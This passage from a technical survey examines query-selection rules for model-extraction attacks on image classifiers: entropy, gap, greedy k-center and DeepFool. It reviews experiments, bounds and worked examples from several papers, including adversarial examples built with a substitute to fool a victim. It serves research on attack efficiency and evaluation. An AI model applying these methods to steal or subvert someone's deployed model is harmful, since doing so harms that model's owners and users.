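High entropy can also mean that an input resembles none of the classes, as when a traffic-sign classifier receives a photograph of a spaniel. The victim's label for that photograph may do little to make the extracted model agree with the victim on real signs. The gap rule can also choose such a photograph if two signs happen to tie for the highest probability. In an in-distribution pool, high entropy is more likely to come from a dark or blurred sign, whose label is more relevant to the inputs on which the attacker wants the models to agree.

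### Overconfident substitutes

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially after many passes over a small labelled set, which is how the extraction loop trains substitutes.

Lewis and Gale had a similar problem with a much simpler model. Their classifier combined evidence from the words in a headline as if the words were independent, which made its probabilities systematically inaccurate. They corrected the probabilities with logistic regression. If $s$ is the total evidence from the words, the corrected probability is

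$$P = \frac{e^{a+bs}}{1+e^{a+bs}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the labelled examples. The value of $b$ reduces exaggerated scores, and $a$ moves the point at which the probability is 0.5.

Suppose the uncorrected model has $a=0$ and $b=1$, and fitting gives $a=-1$ and $b=0.2$. After the correction, the most uncertain headlines have $s=5$, where the uncorrected probability of belonging to the category is 99.3%. Without the correction, the attacker would query headlines near $s=0$, where the corrected probability is 27%. Joshi and colleagues use the same type of correction to get probabilities from support vector machines.

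A common correction for neural networks divides all the raw scores by one constant, fitted to labelled inputs from outside the training set. An attacker who follows Pal and colleagues' procedure already has a validation set for this, so the correction requires no extra queries. Dividing by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged when there are two classes, but with three or more it can change which input a rule selects. If overconfidence multiplied the raw scores of A and B by ten, B's probabilities would be about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the same as C's, and A's would be 0.55, 0.45 and almost zero. The entropy rule would then choose A, because A's entropy would be 0.69 nats and B's 0.40. The gap rule chooses A with or without the scaling. A factor of ten is severe, but the example shows that the entropy rule's choice can depend on calibration as well as on the input.

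Dividing by one constant doesn't help when the substitute is overconfident about only some kinds of input. If it gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class for every picture of a particular sign, both rules rank those pictures near the bottom, so the error goes uncorrected.

The evidence that overconfidence harms query selection in model extraction is indirect. Pal and colleagues found that the entropy rule did worse than random queries in 6 of 20 image experiments. They consider this consistent with earlier research in which uncertainty sampling worked poorly on deep networks. But overconfidence is only one possible cause, since the early substitute models may have been inaccurate or the batches repetitive.

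### Substitutes that are uncertain in the wrong places

In the first few rounds, the substitute has been trained on so few labels that its uncertainty may be almost arbitrary. Joshi and colleagues began with as few as two labelled images in a 100-class problem, and their selection rule initially did about as well as random choice, then clearly better once the labelled set had grown. An extraction attack normally starts with more labels but may still have few per class. A seed set of 1,000 inputs averages only 23 per class across 43 traffic-sign classes, and some classes may have far fewer if the seeds come from a public pool.

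Lewis and Gale warn that a single classifier underestimates the true uncertainty, because many different classifiers may fit the labels collected so far. An alternative, query by committee, draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels and queries an input only if they disagree. In theory, a learner that examines $m$ random inputs this way needs a number of labels proportional to the logarithm of $m$, while its error falls roughly as $1/m$.

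That result assumes noise-free labels, a classifier that can reproduce them perfectly, and a way to randomly draw classifiers that fit the labels seen so far. Lewis and Gale considered all three problematic for real tasks. An attacker who wants to match a victim can satisfy the first two if the victim's architecture is known and it always gives the same input the same label, but the third remains impractical for large networks. The attacker can roughly approximate it by training several networks from different random starting weights and querying the inputs on which they disagree, but this multiplies the training time.

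The starting labels also affect how much the entropy rule's results vary between runs. Karmakar and Basu often found high variance, which they relate to Lewis and Gale's observation that, without a good initial classifier, the learner may sample essentially at random for a long time before finding a rare class. Lewis and Gale avoided this by starting from known members of the category. An attacker who has pictures of the victim's classes could similarly choose a few of each by eye. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is a larger random seed set, which leaves fewer queries for the selection rule.

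Karmakar and Basu's own attack also uses the substitute's known errors. In its last selection stage, it finds the past queries on which the substitute's predictions differ most from the victim's labels and chooses new queries close to them. This can reveal mistakes the substitute makes confidently, but only near inputs the attacker has already queried.

The substitute may be uncertain about an input that the victim classifies confidently. Dziedzic and colleagues suspected that such a mismatch explained an unexpected result on clothing images. The mismatch does not harm the substitute's training, because a label the substitute could not have predicted is useful however confident the victim is. It matters more when the victim's owner charges for queries according to the victim's uncertainty.

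### Batches of near-duplicates

Both rules score each input separately, so similar inputs tend to get similar scores. Suppose a pool contains 30 consecutive video frames of a damaged road sign. If the substitute is uncertain about one frame, it is probably uncertain about them all, and a batch of 700 queries may include all 30. Training on the victim's label for one frame would remove most of the uncertainty about the others, but the attacker retrains the substitute only after querying the whole batch.

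Smaller batches reduce the waste. Lewis and Gale recommend selecting one example at a time where possible, and larger batches when scoring takes a lot of computation. They used batches of four, taking the two closest examples on each side of 0.5. Identical headlines get the same score and fall on the same side, so exact duplicates can fill at most half of a batch if there are candidates on both sides. This method doesn't prevent near-duplicates, and it would be harder to apply to a victim with many classes.

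Li and colleagues warn that inputs selected for uncertainty may all come from one small region of the input space. They rank the candidates twice, once by entropy or gap and once by distance from the nearest input already queried, with the most distant first. They add the two ranks and query the candidates with the lowest totals. A candidate that comes 1st for entropy and 40th for distance has a total of 41, so they would choose one that comes 10th and 15th, with a total of 25, before it.

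This keeps the attacker from returning to regions covered in earlier rounds, but the distances are measured only to past queries, not to other candidates in the same batch. Two near-identical images far from all past queries can therefore both rank highly, and the attacker may send both. Karmakar and Basu instead compare the candidates with each other. They take the inputs with the highest entropy, group them by how small changes to each input would affect its entropy, and keep those closest to the group centres.

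### An early test of both rules in extraction

Li and colleagues tested both rules on victims that classify MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their attacker wants to use the substitute to create adversarial examples that also fool the victim. The attack starts with 100 images of the kind the victim classifies, ten from each class. In each round, the attacker uses the substitute to guide changes to images from the current training set. The selection rules then choose queries from these altered images, whereas in pool-based extraction they choose from natural ones.

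The researchers first compared six ways to generate candidates. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that alters the prediction, gave the best overall results. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both methods produce images that cross the substitute's decision boundary, while simpler methods may stop short of it. (Here DeepFool generates the images that the attacker sends, whereas the DeepFool selection rule sends inputs unaltered.)

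They then compared random selection, the entropy rule and the gap rule, each with and without the distance ranking. They describe the entropy rule as scoring the current training set, but this appears to be a slip, because their algorithm selects from the new candidates. They also included an earlier attack that roughly doubles its queries in each of the first few rounds and later switches to random selection. The table gives the query counts they report for the earlier attack and the entropy rule when the Carlini–Wagner attack generates the candidates. The first and third rows give the victim's accuracy on adversarial examples made with the substitute, so lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

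| Goal | Earlier attack | Entropy rule | Entropy rule with distance ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: reduce the victim's accuracy to 10% | more than 10,000 | over 1,600 | 600 |
| MNIST: reach 85% agreement | not stated | over 600 | 200 |
| CIFAR-10: reduce the victim's accuracy to 10% | more than 25,600 | over 5,000 | 400 |

Li and colleagues conclude that their method can save more than 90% of queries, but in these figures only the version with the distance ranking does. The entropy rule alone saves roughly 80% to 85%. The earlier attack is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of selection because it sends its queries on a different schedule. Random selection from the same candidates would be a fairer comparison, but Li and colleagues plot those results without stating query counts.

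The comparison of generation methods gives a better idea of the gain on MNIST. With the Carlini–Wagner attack and no selection rule, the victim's accuracy fell to 12.0% after 3,200 queries and 6.9% after 6,400, so it probably reached 10% between those two points. The entropy rule needed between a quarter and a half as many queries to reach that level, and the distance ranking reduced this to between an eleventh and a fifth.

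The CIFAR-10 result is harder to believe. Without selection, 25,600 queries left the victim's accuracy at 33.8%, so a drop to 10% with 400 selected queries is surprising. The measurements were also noisy. The six generation methods should have performed alike when they had only the 100 starting images to train on, but the victim's accuracy, averaged over five runs for each method, ranged from 45% to 57%.

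Li and colleagues state query counts for the entropy rule but not for the gap rule, which makes the two difficult to compare. They found that the entropy rule performed best on CIFAR-10 when DeepFool generated the candidates. The type of candidate may have contributed, because images altered just enough to cross a boundary nearly all have a small gap. The gap rule therefore has little basis for choosing among them, while their entropies can still differ. Natural photographs have a much wider range of gaps, so the entropy rule's advantage may not extend to them.

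## How does greedy k-center pick a batch that covers the pool?

The greedy k-center rule avoids the near-duplicates that can fill a batch under the entropy and gap rules. It scores an input by its distance to the nearest input the attacker has already labelled or chosen, so a near-copy of a chosen input scores close to zero. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted the rule to deep image classifiers after finding that uncertainty rules worked poorly for large batches.

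The aim is coverage, meaning that every input in the pool should end up close to one whose label the attacker knows. Let $D$ be the inputs already labelled, $S$ a batch of up to $k$ new ones, and $\Delta(x_i, x_j)$ the distance between two inputs. The covering radius is the largest distance from any pool input to its nearest labelled or chosen input, and the objective is to make it as small as possible:

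$$\min_{|S|\le k}\ \max_{i}\ \min_{j\in D\cup S}\ \Delta(x_i,x_j).$$

The inner minimum is the distance from a pool input to the nearest labelled or chosen input. The maximum is the largest such distance in the pool, and the outer minimum picks the batch that makes it as small as possible. This is the k-center problem, which a council also faces when it places fire stations to shorten the longest drive to any house.

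The formula Dziedzic and colleagues give is the k-center objective, although they call the rule a "k-nearest neighbour algorithm". A k-nearest neighbour algorithm classifies an input using the labels of the $k$ closest labelled inputs, and doesn't choose queries. In their formula, $k$ is the total number of old and new labelled inputs, while Sener and Savarese count only the new ones.

### The greedy algorithm

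The k-center problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm that always finds the best batch. Greedy k-center, also called farthest-first traversal, builds a batch one input at a time.

1. For every unlabelled input in the pool, compute the distance to the nearest labelled input.
2. Choose the input for which this distance is largest.
3. For every remaining input, compute the distance to the new choice and keep it if it is smaller than the old one.
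4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

None of these steps uses the labels of the chosen inputs, so the attacker can assemble the whole batch before sending any of it.

Greedy k-center spends most of its time computing distances. In the earlier example of 100,000 pictures, 1,000 seeds and batches of 700, the first round computes 99 million distances in step 1 and another 69 million in step 3, while the entropy rule computes only 99,000 scores. This is still manageable. When Sener and Savarese chose 5,000 images from a dataset of 50,000 with 10,000 already labelled, the distances took 104 seconds on a desktop processor and the greedy selection took 2 seconds.

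### Why the radius is at most twice the optimum

Let $r$ be the radius that the greedy algorithm leaves, and $r^*$ the smallest radius that any batch of $k$ inputs could leave. When the algorithm finishes, some pool input $q$ lies at distance $r$ from its nearest labelled or chosen input. Together, $q$ and the $k$ greedy choices make $k+1$ inputs.

Any two members of this group are at least $r$ apart, and each is at least $r$ from every input in $D$. If the algorithm had ever chosen an input closer than $r$ to the existing ones, $q$ would have been farther away then, and the algorithm would have chosen $q$ instead.

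Now consider the best possible batch. Every member of the group lies within $r^*$ of an input in $D$ or in that batch. If one of them lies within $r^*$ of an input in $D$, then $r \le r^*$. Otherwise all $k+1$ members lie within $r^*$ of the $k$ inputs in the best batch, so two of them, $a$ and $b$, must share the same one, $c$. By the triangle inequality,

$$r \le \Delta(a,b) \le \Delta(a,c)+\Delta(c,b) \le 2r^*.$$

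The greedy algorithm can choose a batch with a larger radius than necessary. Suppose the attacker has labelled an input at 0 on a line, the pool contains inputs at 8, 12 and 16, and one query remains. The algorithm takes 16, the farthest from 0. The input at 8 is then 8 away from both labelled inputs, so the radius is 8. Querying 12 instead would have given a radius of 4, because the inputs at 8 and 16 are each 4 away from it. With a second query, the algorithm would take 8 and reach a radius of 4, and no other pair gives a smaller radius.

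Sener and Savarese narrow this gap with an integer program. The optimal radius lies between half the greedy radius and the full greedy radius, so they run a binary search over that range, checking at each step whether a batch with the given radius exists. This added about four minutes to the selection of 5,000 images and slightly improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their main results come from this version, whereas Pal and colleagues use the greedy one in their extraction attack.

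### What a small radius guarantees

Sener and Savarese justify the objective with a bound on what they call the core-set loss. A core-set is a small subset that can stand in for a whole dataset when training a model. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and the core-set loss is the difference between the model's average loss on the whole pool and its average loss on the labelled inputs. If $r$ is the covering radius, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

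$$\text{core-set loss} \ \le\ r\,(\lambda_\ell+\lambda_\eta LC)+\sqrt{\frac{L^2\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $n$ the size of the pool and $L$ the largest possible loss. The constants $\lambda_\ell$ and $\lambda_\eta$ limit how fast the loss and the true class probabilities can change as the input changes. The theorem assumes that such limits exist and that the trained model has zero loss on every labelled input.

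The proof compares each pool input with a labelled input at most $r$ away, where the loss is zero. Over that distance, the loss for any class can rise by at most $\lambda_\ell r$. The probability of each class can shift by up to $\lambda_\eta r$, which adds at most $\lambda_\eta LCr$ for $C$ classes with a loss of up to $L$ each. The square-root term accounts for randomness in the labels. The number of labelled inputs doesn't appear in the bound, so a new label improves the bound only if it reduces the radius $r$.

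Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, examined whether the bound is ever small enough to matter. His argument fits model extraction well because it concerns deterministic labels, which a victim provides if it always returns the same class for the same input. With such labels, the probability of a class jumps from 0 to 1 between two inputs in different classes. If the closest such pair in the pool is a distance $\delta$ apart, then $\lambda_\eta$ must be at least $1/\delta$. The loss can never exceed $L$, so a bound above $L$ gives no information, and getting it below $L$ requires

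$$r < \frac{\delta}{C}.$$

But once $r$ is below $\delta$, every pool input has the same label as its nearest labelled neighbour, so the attacker could fill in each missing label by copying that neighbour's label. For ten classes, the bound becomes informative only at a radius ten times smaller than $\delta$.

Equilbey measured these distances on 2,000 MNIST digits. In raw pixel space, $\delta$ was 3.78, so the radius would have to fall below 0.38. The two most similar images in the pool were 1.45 apart, so reaching that radius would require labelling the entire pool. Even to bring the radius below $\delta$, greedy k-center had to label 89.5% of the pool. An attacker who queries a tenth of a pool therefore gets no useful guarantee from the theorem, though greedy k-center may still work in practice.

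The bound also applies only to loss on the pool. Sener and Savarese assume that the pool and future test inputs come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when an attacker uses ImageNet images to extract a traffic-sign classifier, so covering ImageNet thoroughly doesn't guarantee low loss on traffic signs.

For deterministic labels, Equilbey derives a tighter bound that replaces the largest distance with the mean distance $\bar r$ from a pool input to its nearest labelled input:

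$$\text{pool loss}\ \le\ \text{weighted training loss}+(\lambda_\ell+L\lambda_\eta)\,\bar r.$$

Here the training loss doesn't have to be zero, and it weights each labelled input in proportion to the number of pool inputs nearest to it. The factor $C$ and the allowance for chance both disappear. This version was also uninformative in all his image experiments, but it suggests that an attacker should care more about the typical distance than the largest one.

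### How the rule performed on images

Sener and Savarese tested their method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) using VGG-16, a 16-layer network, and averaged the results over five random starting sets. On all three datasets, their method gave higher accuracy than random selection, several uncertainty rules and a clustering method. The margin was largest when the network also learned from the unlabelled images. They attribute this to better features, which make distances more meaningful.

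Random selection also beat the uncertainty rules in these tests, and even beat an "oracle" that used the true labels to favour the images on which the network had the highest loss. A plot of 1,000 images chosen by the oracle shows large areas of the dataset with no selections, while the k-center choices are spread evenly. This supports the explanation that uncertainty rules waste much of a large batch on similar images.

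### Where to measure distance

The results depend on how distance is measured. Two photographs of the same sign can differ in thousands of pixels if one is slightly off-centre, so comparing pixels is a poor choice. Sener and Savarese use the Euclidean distance between the activations of the network's final fully connected layer, the numbers it computes shortly before its final probabilities. Karmakar and Basu cite this version for the k-center baseline in their extraction experiments.

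Pal and colleagues instead compare the probability vectors that the substitute predicts. An input becomes a list of $J$ probabilities, one per class, and two inputs with the same probabilities have a distance of zero however different they look. Pal and colleagues square the Euclidean distance, which doesn't change which input is farthest. (The factor of two applies to the unsquared distance, since squared distances break the triangle inequality.)

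A fully confident prediction gives one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Two such predictions for different classes have a squared distance of 2, the largest possible. If the pool includes a confident example of some class but the labelled inputs don't, greedy k-center tends to choose one early, which helps to balance the classes.

Now suppose the labelled inputs include a fully confident example of every class. The squared distance from an input with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_J$ to the example of class $c$ is

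$$(1-p_c)^2+\sum_{i\neq c}p_i^2 = 1-2p_c+\sum_{i=1}^{J}p_i^2.$$

This is smallest for the most probable class, so if $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability, the input's score is

$$s = 1-2p_{\max}+\sum_{i=1}^{J}p_i^2.$$

No probability exceeds $p_{\max}$ and they all add up to 1, so the sum of squares is at most $p_{\max}$. The score is therefore at most $1-p_{\max}$. Since $p_{\max}$ cannot be less than $1/J$,

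$$s \le 1-\frac{1}{J},$$

and only the uniform vector, with probability $1/J$ on every class, reaches this limit. In this space, then, the rule also looks for uncertainty once it has covered the confident examples. With ten classes, the uniform vector scores 0.90, an exact tie between two classes scores 0.50, and a prediction of 0.90 for one class and 0.10 for another scores 0.02.

If confident examples of all three classes are already labelled, the three inputs used earlier to compare the entropy and gap rules score 0.49 for A (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), 0.54 for B (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and 0.015 for C (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The k-center rule picks B first, as the entropy rule does. A is fairly close to B, so A's score then falls to 0.13. An input with a near-tie between the other two classes (0.01, 0.50, 0.49) would still score 0.23, so the k-center rule would take it before A, whereas the entropy rule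 scores the two equally.

This diversity is limited to the substitute's predictions. All the images that the substitute confidently labels "frog" have almost the same probability vector, so after choosing one, the rule is unlikely to choose another, even if the victim labels half of them toads or leaves. Like the entropy and gap rules, it therefore tends to miss the substitute's confident mistakes. Distances between activations work better because two images confidently labeled "frog" can still have very different activations.

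### Outliers and sparse regions

A single unusual input can determine the covering radius. If a thousand inputs lie between 0 and 10 and one lies at 100, an attacker who has labelled only inputs below 10 will query the one at 100 first. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested greedy selection on photographs, and the choices included aeroplanes against deep green or black backgrounds, an overexposed sunset, and cars and birds partly hidden by bushes or fences. Models trained on small selections had low accuracy because the algorithm selects representative images only after it has covered the outliers.

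Equilbey found the same tendency on MNIST. Greedy k-center gave the smallest radius but a larger mean distance to the pool than random selection, because labelling isolated digits left most of the others farther from a labelled neighbour. He also tested greedy k-medoids, which at each step adds the input that most reduces the mean distance. K-medoids beat random selection on both of his image datasets with every distance he tried. On a set of small digit images, with 148 labels and a network retrained after each batch, the error rate was 2.5 percentage points lower with k-center than with random selection, and 3.1 points lower with k-medoids.

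Sener and Savarese had earlier found a similar clustering method ineffective. They suggest that it selects typical images, which the random starting set already covers well. The two results are compatible because Equilbey's version accounts for the labelled images, which avoids this problem, and his budgets were far smaller. An attacker who can make only a few hundred queries has more reason to choose typical inputs than one who can make 10,000.

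One remedy for outliers is to let the algorithm ignore a few of them. Sener and Savarese's integer program may leave one input in 10,000 uncovered, or about five in a pool of 50,000. The plain greedy algorithm doesn't ignore any. Measuring distance between probability vectors also helps, because no squared distance can exceed 2. A strange photograph then gets a high score only if the substitute's prediction for it is unusual.

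Kim and Shin (2022), in *In Defense of Core-set*, argue that the rule should select more from sparse regions. They trained a network on 3,000 random CIFAR-10 images and estimated the density around each of the other images from its 20 nearest neighbours. Density and the entropy of the network's predictions had a correlation of −0.71, so the network tended to be less certain about images in sparse regions. Kim and Shin explain this by the common assumption that decision boundaries run through the gaps between clusters.

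The density-aware method divides the pool into four groups by density and runs greedy k-center separately in each. The smaller groups, which are usually the sparse ones, get a larger share of the batch. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs. Repeated MNIST contains three slightly different copies of every digit. LearnLoss is an uncertainty method that trains a model to predict the loss on each image.

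| Dataset and share labelled | Random (%) | LearnLoss (%) | K-center (%) | Density-aware k-center (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4% | 59.9 | 66.2 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 79.5 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 87.0 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| Repeated MNIST, 0.4% | 88.2 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 92.1 |
| Repeated MNIST, 1% | 93.1 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 96.0 |
| Repeated MNIST, 2% | 94.7 | 94.5 | 96.5 | 97.6 |

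Ordinary k-center beat random selection by 2.5 to 2.8 points on CIFAR-10. The uncertainty method did better at first but lost its advantage as the labelled set grew. On the dataset with duplicates, it ended slightly below random selection and 2 points below k-center. The density-aware method had the highest accuracy in every row, although Kim and Shin tuned its settings on CIFAR-10, which may exaggerate its lead there.

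These results contradict the complaint about outliers less directly than they seem to. Every CIFAR-10 image belongs to one of ten classes, so an image in a sparse region is quite likely to lie between two of them. In a public pool, an image in a sparse region may be unlike anything the victim was built to classify. *Density Matters* (2023) objects that Kim and Shin's method still relies on extreme inputs, and proposes giving each chosen input its own covering radius.

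Another modification multiplies each distance by the network's uncertainty. *Improving greedy core-set configurations for active learning with uncertainty-scaled distances* (2022) reports that this significantly reduces the number of labels needed on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, especially with large batches. Pal and colleagues similarly combine k-center with the DeepFool rule because a diverse batch may contain many inputs that are individually of little use.

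### Many dimensions and many classes

Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the squared distance between two random inputs has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/d}$ times its mean, where $d$ is the number of features. This ratio is 45% for 10 features and 2% for 4,096. With 4,096 features, the farthest input is hardly farther than any other, so choosing it is close to arbitrary. Real activations are strongly correlated, which makes the problem less severe than these figures suggest.

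Halving the coverage radius in $d$ dimensions also takes roughly $2^d$ times as many queries. Pal and colleagues' compact space has nine free dimensions, because its ten probabilities add up to one. Even there, halving the radius could take about 500 times as many queries if the pool fills that space.

In *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022), k-center often did better than querying near the decision boundary when labels were scarce, but on some datasets it produced a larger error than labelling inputs chosen at random. The paper suggests this happens because k-center doesn't avoid inputs near the true boundary, which can mislead the classifier when there are many features and few labels. The usual worry about a diverse batch is the opposite, that it contains too few inputs near the boundary.

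Sener and Savarese found their method less effective on CIFAR-100 than on the two ten-class datasets, and attributed this to the factor $C$ in their bound. That explanation is doubtful, since Equilbey's version of the bound for deterministic labels has no such factor, and neither bound was informative in his image experiments. With 100 classes, a network also has fewer examples of each class to learn from, so poorer features are another possible cause.

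Having many classes is a problem when greedy k-center uses probability vectors, because confident predictions for any two different classes are equally far apart and the rule can't rank one uncovered class above another. If the victim has 1,000 classes and the attacker's seed set covers few of them, confident examples could fill a whole batch of 700 before the rule starts to prioritise uncertain ones. With the 43 classes of German traffic signs, this stage would be short.

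### Distances from a poor early substitute

Both versions of the rule get their distances from the substitute, so they also depend on how many labels it has learned from. Equilbey tested k-center on MNIST with four distance measures that used no labels, such as raw pixels, and four that used features from a network trained on between 100 and 20,000 labelled images. With all four label-free measures, k-center produced a less accurate classifier than random selection.

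He also chose labelled images at random and counted how often the nearest one showed a different digit. The learned features did better than all the label-free measures on this test only when the network had trained on at least 1,000 images, and not when it had trained on 100. A seed set of 1,000 therefore seems adequate for handwritten digits, but harder tasks may need more, as may a substitute trained only on ImageNet pictures labelled by a digit classifier.

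An attacker could compute distances using features from a public network already trained on a large image collection, instead of features from the substitute. These features would be good from the first round and require no queries. But they would not reflect how the victim separates its inputs into classes, so two traffic signs that the victim must distinguish might have almost identical features in a network trained on animals and furniture.

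## How does DeepFool selection find inputs near the decision boundary?

The DeepFool rule ranks pool inputs by their distance to the substitute's decision boundary. For an image, that distance is the size of the smallest change to its pixels that makes the substitute predict a different class. Computing it exactly is intractable for a deep network, so the rule uses an estimate. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard developed the estimation method in *DeepFool* (2015) to create adversarial examples and to measure how easily a classifier is fooled. In *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (2018), Ducoffe and Precioso then used it to choose which images to label.

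### The shortest step to a flat boundary

The simplest case is a classifier with two classes and a flat boundary. It computes a score

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. (Here $f$ is the substitute's score. In the formula for agreement, it was the victim's predicted class.) The boundary is where the score is zero.

Adding a change $r$ to the input gives a score of $f(x)+w\cdot r$, so reaching the boundary requires $w\cdot r=-f(x)$. Any part of $r$ perpendicular to $w$ makes the change longer without affecting the score. The shortest change therefore points along $w$, and solving for its length gives

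$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \|r\|=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|}.$$

Suppose $f(x)=3x_1+4x_2-10$ and the input is $(4, 2)$. The score is 10 and the length of $w=(3, 4)$ is 5, so the boundary is 2 away. The formula gives a step of $(-1.2, -1.6)$, which leads to $(2.8, 0.4)$, where the score is zero.

### Curved boundaries

A neural network has no single list of weights $w$, but its gradient $\nabla f(x)$ shows how the score changes for small changes to the input. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear around the current point $x_i$ and takes the step

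$$r_i=-\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x_i).$$

Because the real boundary curves, this step usually lands somewhat off it. DeepFool then recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again, repeating until the predicted class changes. The estimated perturbation is the sum of all the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that, with two classes, this procedure is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

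DeepFool's steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. For example, if $f(x)=x^2-4$, with a boundary at 2, and the input starts at 3, the first three steps reach 2.167, 2.006 and 2.00001. Multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02 moves the input to 1.98, on the other side. In their experiments on image classifiers, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps.

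### More than two classes

With several classes, the class $a$ that the substitute currently predicts has a boundary with each other class $k$, where the scores $f_a$ and $f_k$ are equal. At each iteration, DeepFool estimates the distance from the input to each of these boundaries and moves the input towards the nearest one.

1. For every rival class $k$, compute the score difference $f_k(x_i)-f_a(x_i)$ and the gradient difference $\nabla f_k(x_i)-\nabla f_a(x_i)$.
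2. Find the rival $l$ with the smallest estimated distance:

$$l=\arg\min_{k\neq a}\frac{|f_k(x_i)-f_a(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x_i)-\nabla f_a(x_i)\|}.$$

3. Step to the estimated boundary with that rival:

$$r_i=\frac{|f_l(x_i)-f_a(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x_i)-\nabla f_a(x_i)\|^2}\,\big(\nabla f_l(x_i)-\nabla f_a(x_i)\big).$$

4. Stop if the substitute no longer predicts class $a$. Otherwise repeat from the new point.

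For a linear model, the first step gives exactly the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, because the inputs assigned to class $a$ fill a region with flat sides and the shortest way out is through the nearest side. For a network, the scores and gradients change between iterations, so the nearest rival class can change too.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that DeepFool can't generate examples that the model will assign to a chosen class. This is a drawback for an attacker who wants a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, but it doesn't affect query selection, which needs only the distance to the nearest boundary.

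### From an attack to a selection rule

Ducoffe and Precioso wanted to query inputs near the boundary because theory suggests that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. They didn't trust the network's probabilities to identify these inputs, since adversarial examples show that a network can be very confident and still wrong. One alternative is to measure the distance from each input to the nearest input that the network assigns to another class, but this is slow and usually overestimates the distance to the boundary. They chose DeepFool over stronger adversarial attacks because it is fast and has no settings to tune.

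In each round, their method trains a network on the labelled images and draws a random set of candidates from the pool. It runs DeepFool on every candidate and requests labels for those with the smallest perturbations. It then adds each newly labelled image and its perturbed copy to the training set, both with the original's label, so 500 labels provide about 1,000 training images.

In their extraction attack, Pal and colleagues use the DeepFool perturbation only to rank inputs. They train the substitute model on the original inputs and the victim model's outputs, without adding the perturbed copies.

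Discarding the copies makes sense if the attacker wants the substitute to agree with the victim. Ducoffe and Precioso say that sharing the original's label with its copy can't corrupt the training set, because a slightly altered image still shows the same object. That is a good argument when the goal is to predict the true class, but an adversarial example made with the substitute often fools the victim too. The victim would then label the copy differently from the original, and training the substitute on the original's label would teach it to disagree with the victim. The attacker could query the copy to get the victim's label, but that would use up part of the budget.

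### Why DeepFool and the gap rule can disagree

The gap rule, which picks the smallest difference between the top two probabilities, also looks for inputs near the boundary. But it measures how close the probabilities are to a tie, while DeepFool measures how much the input would have to change to produce one. In a linear softmax model, the distance from an input in class $a$ to its boundary with class $b$ is

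$$\frac{z_a-z_b}{\|w_a-w_b\|},$$

where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the logits and $w_a$ and $w_b$ the weights for the two classes. The gap depends on the logits alone.

Suppose a model has three classes, with $\|w_1-w_2\|=5$ and $\|w_1-w_3\|=1$. The pool contains two inputs, P and Q, and the model assigns both to class 1.

| Input | Logits | Gap | Distance to class 2 | Distance to class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
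| P | 2, 1, −5 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Q | 2, −5, 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The gap rule picks Q because its top two logits differ by only 0.5, while P's differ by 1. DeepFool picks P because it is closer to the decision boundary. P's top two classes are 1 and 2, and the difference between their logits can change by up to 5 per unit of movement, so P only has to move 0.2 to reach the boundary. Q's top two classes are 1 and 3, and the difference between their logits changes by at most 1 per unit, so Q has to move 0.5.

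The nearest boundary may not involve the second most probable class. For an input with logits of 2, 1 and 1.5, class 3 is the second most probable and its boundary is 0.5 away, but the boundary with class 2 is only 0.2 away. The gap rule would ignore class 2 for this input. With two classes and a linear model, DeepFool and the gap rule produce the same ranking, because every distance has the same denominator. In a neural network, the gradient varies between inputs, so the rankings can differ even with two classes.

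The better rule depends on how the substitute's boundaries are wrong. If each boundary is likely to be misplaced by about the same distance, the inputs the substitute may misclassify are those within that distance, and DeepFool finds them however steeply the scores change. But a steep change may mean that the substitute has already learned where classes 1 and 2 meet from many labels, while a gentle change may mean that it was trained on few examples there, which would make Q's label more useful.

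DeepFool is also less sensitive to one kind of overconfidence. If training multiplies every logit by ten, the gradients also grow tenfold, so the distances don't change. The same scaling can reverse the entropy rule's choice, as the earlier example of inputs A and B showed.

The distance to the decision boundary depends on the input's scale. In a linear classifier with no constant term, halving the brightness of an image halves its logits and its distance to every boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the norm of each perturbation by the norm of the image when they measure a classifier's robustness. Ducoffe and Precioso don't make this adjustment when they select inputs, so their rule may favour dark images in a pool with widely varying brightness.

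### Experiments in active learning

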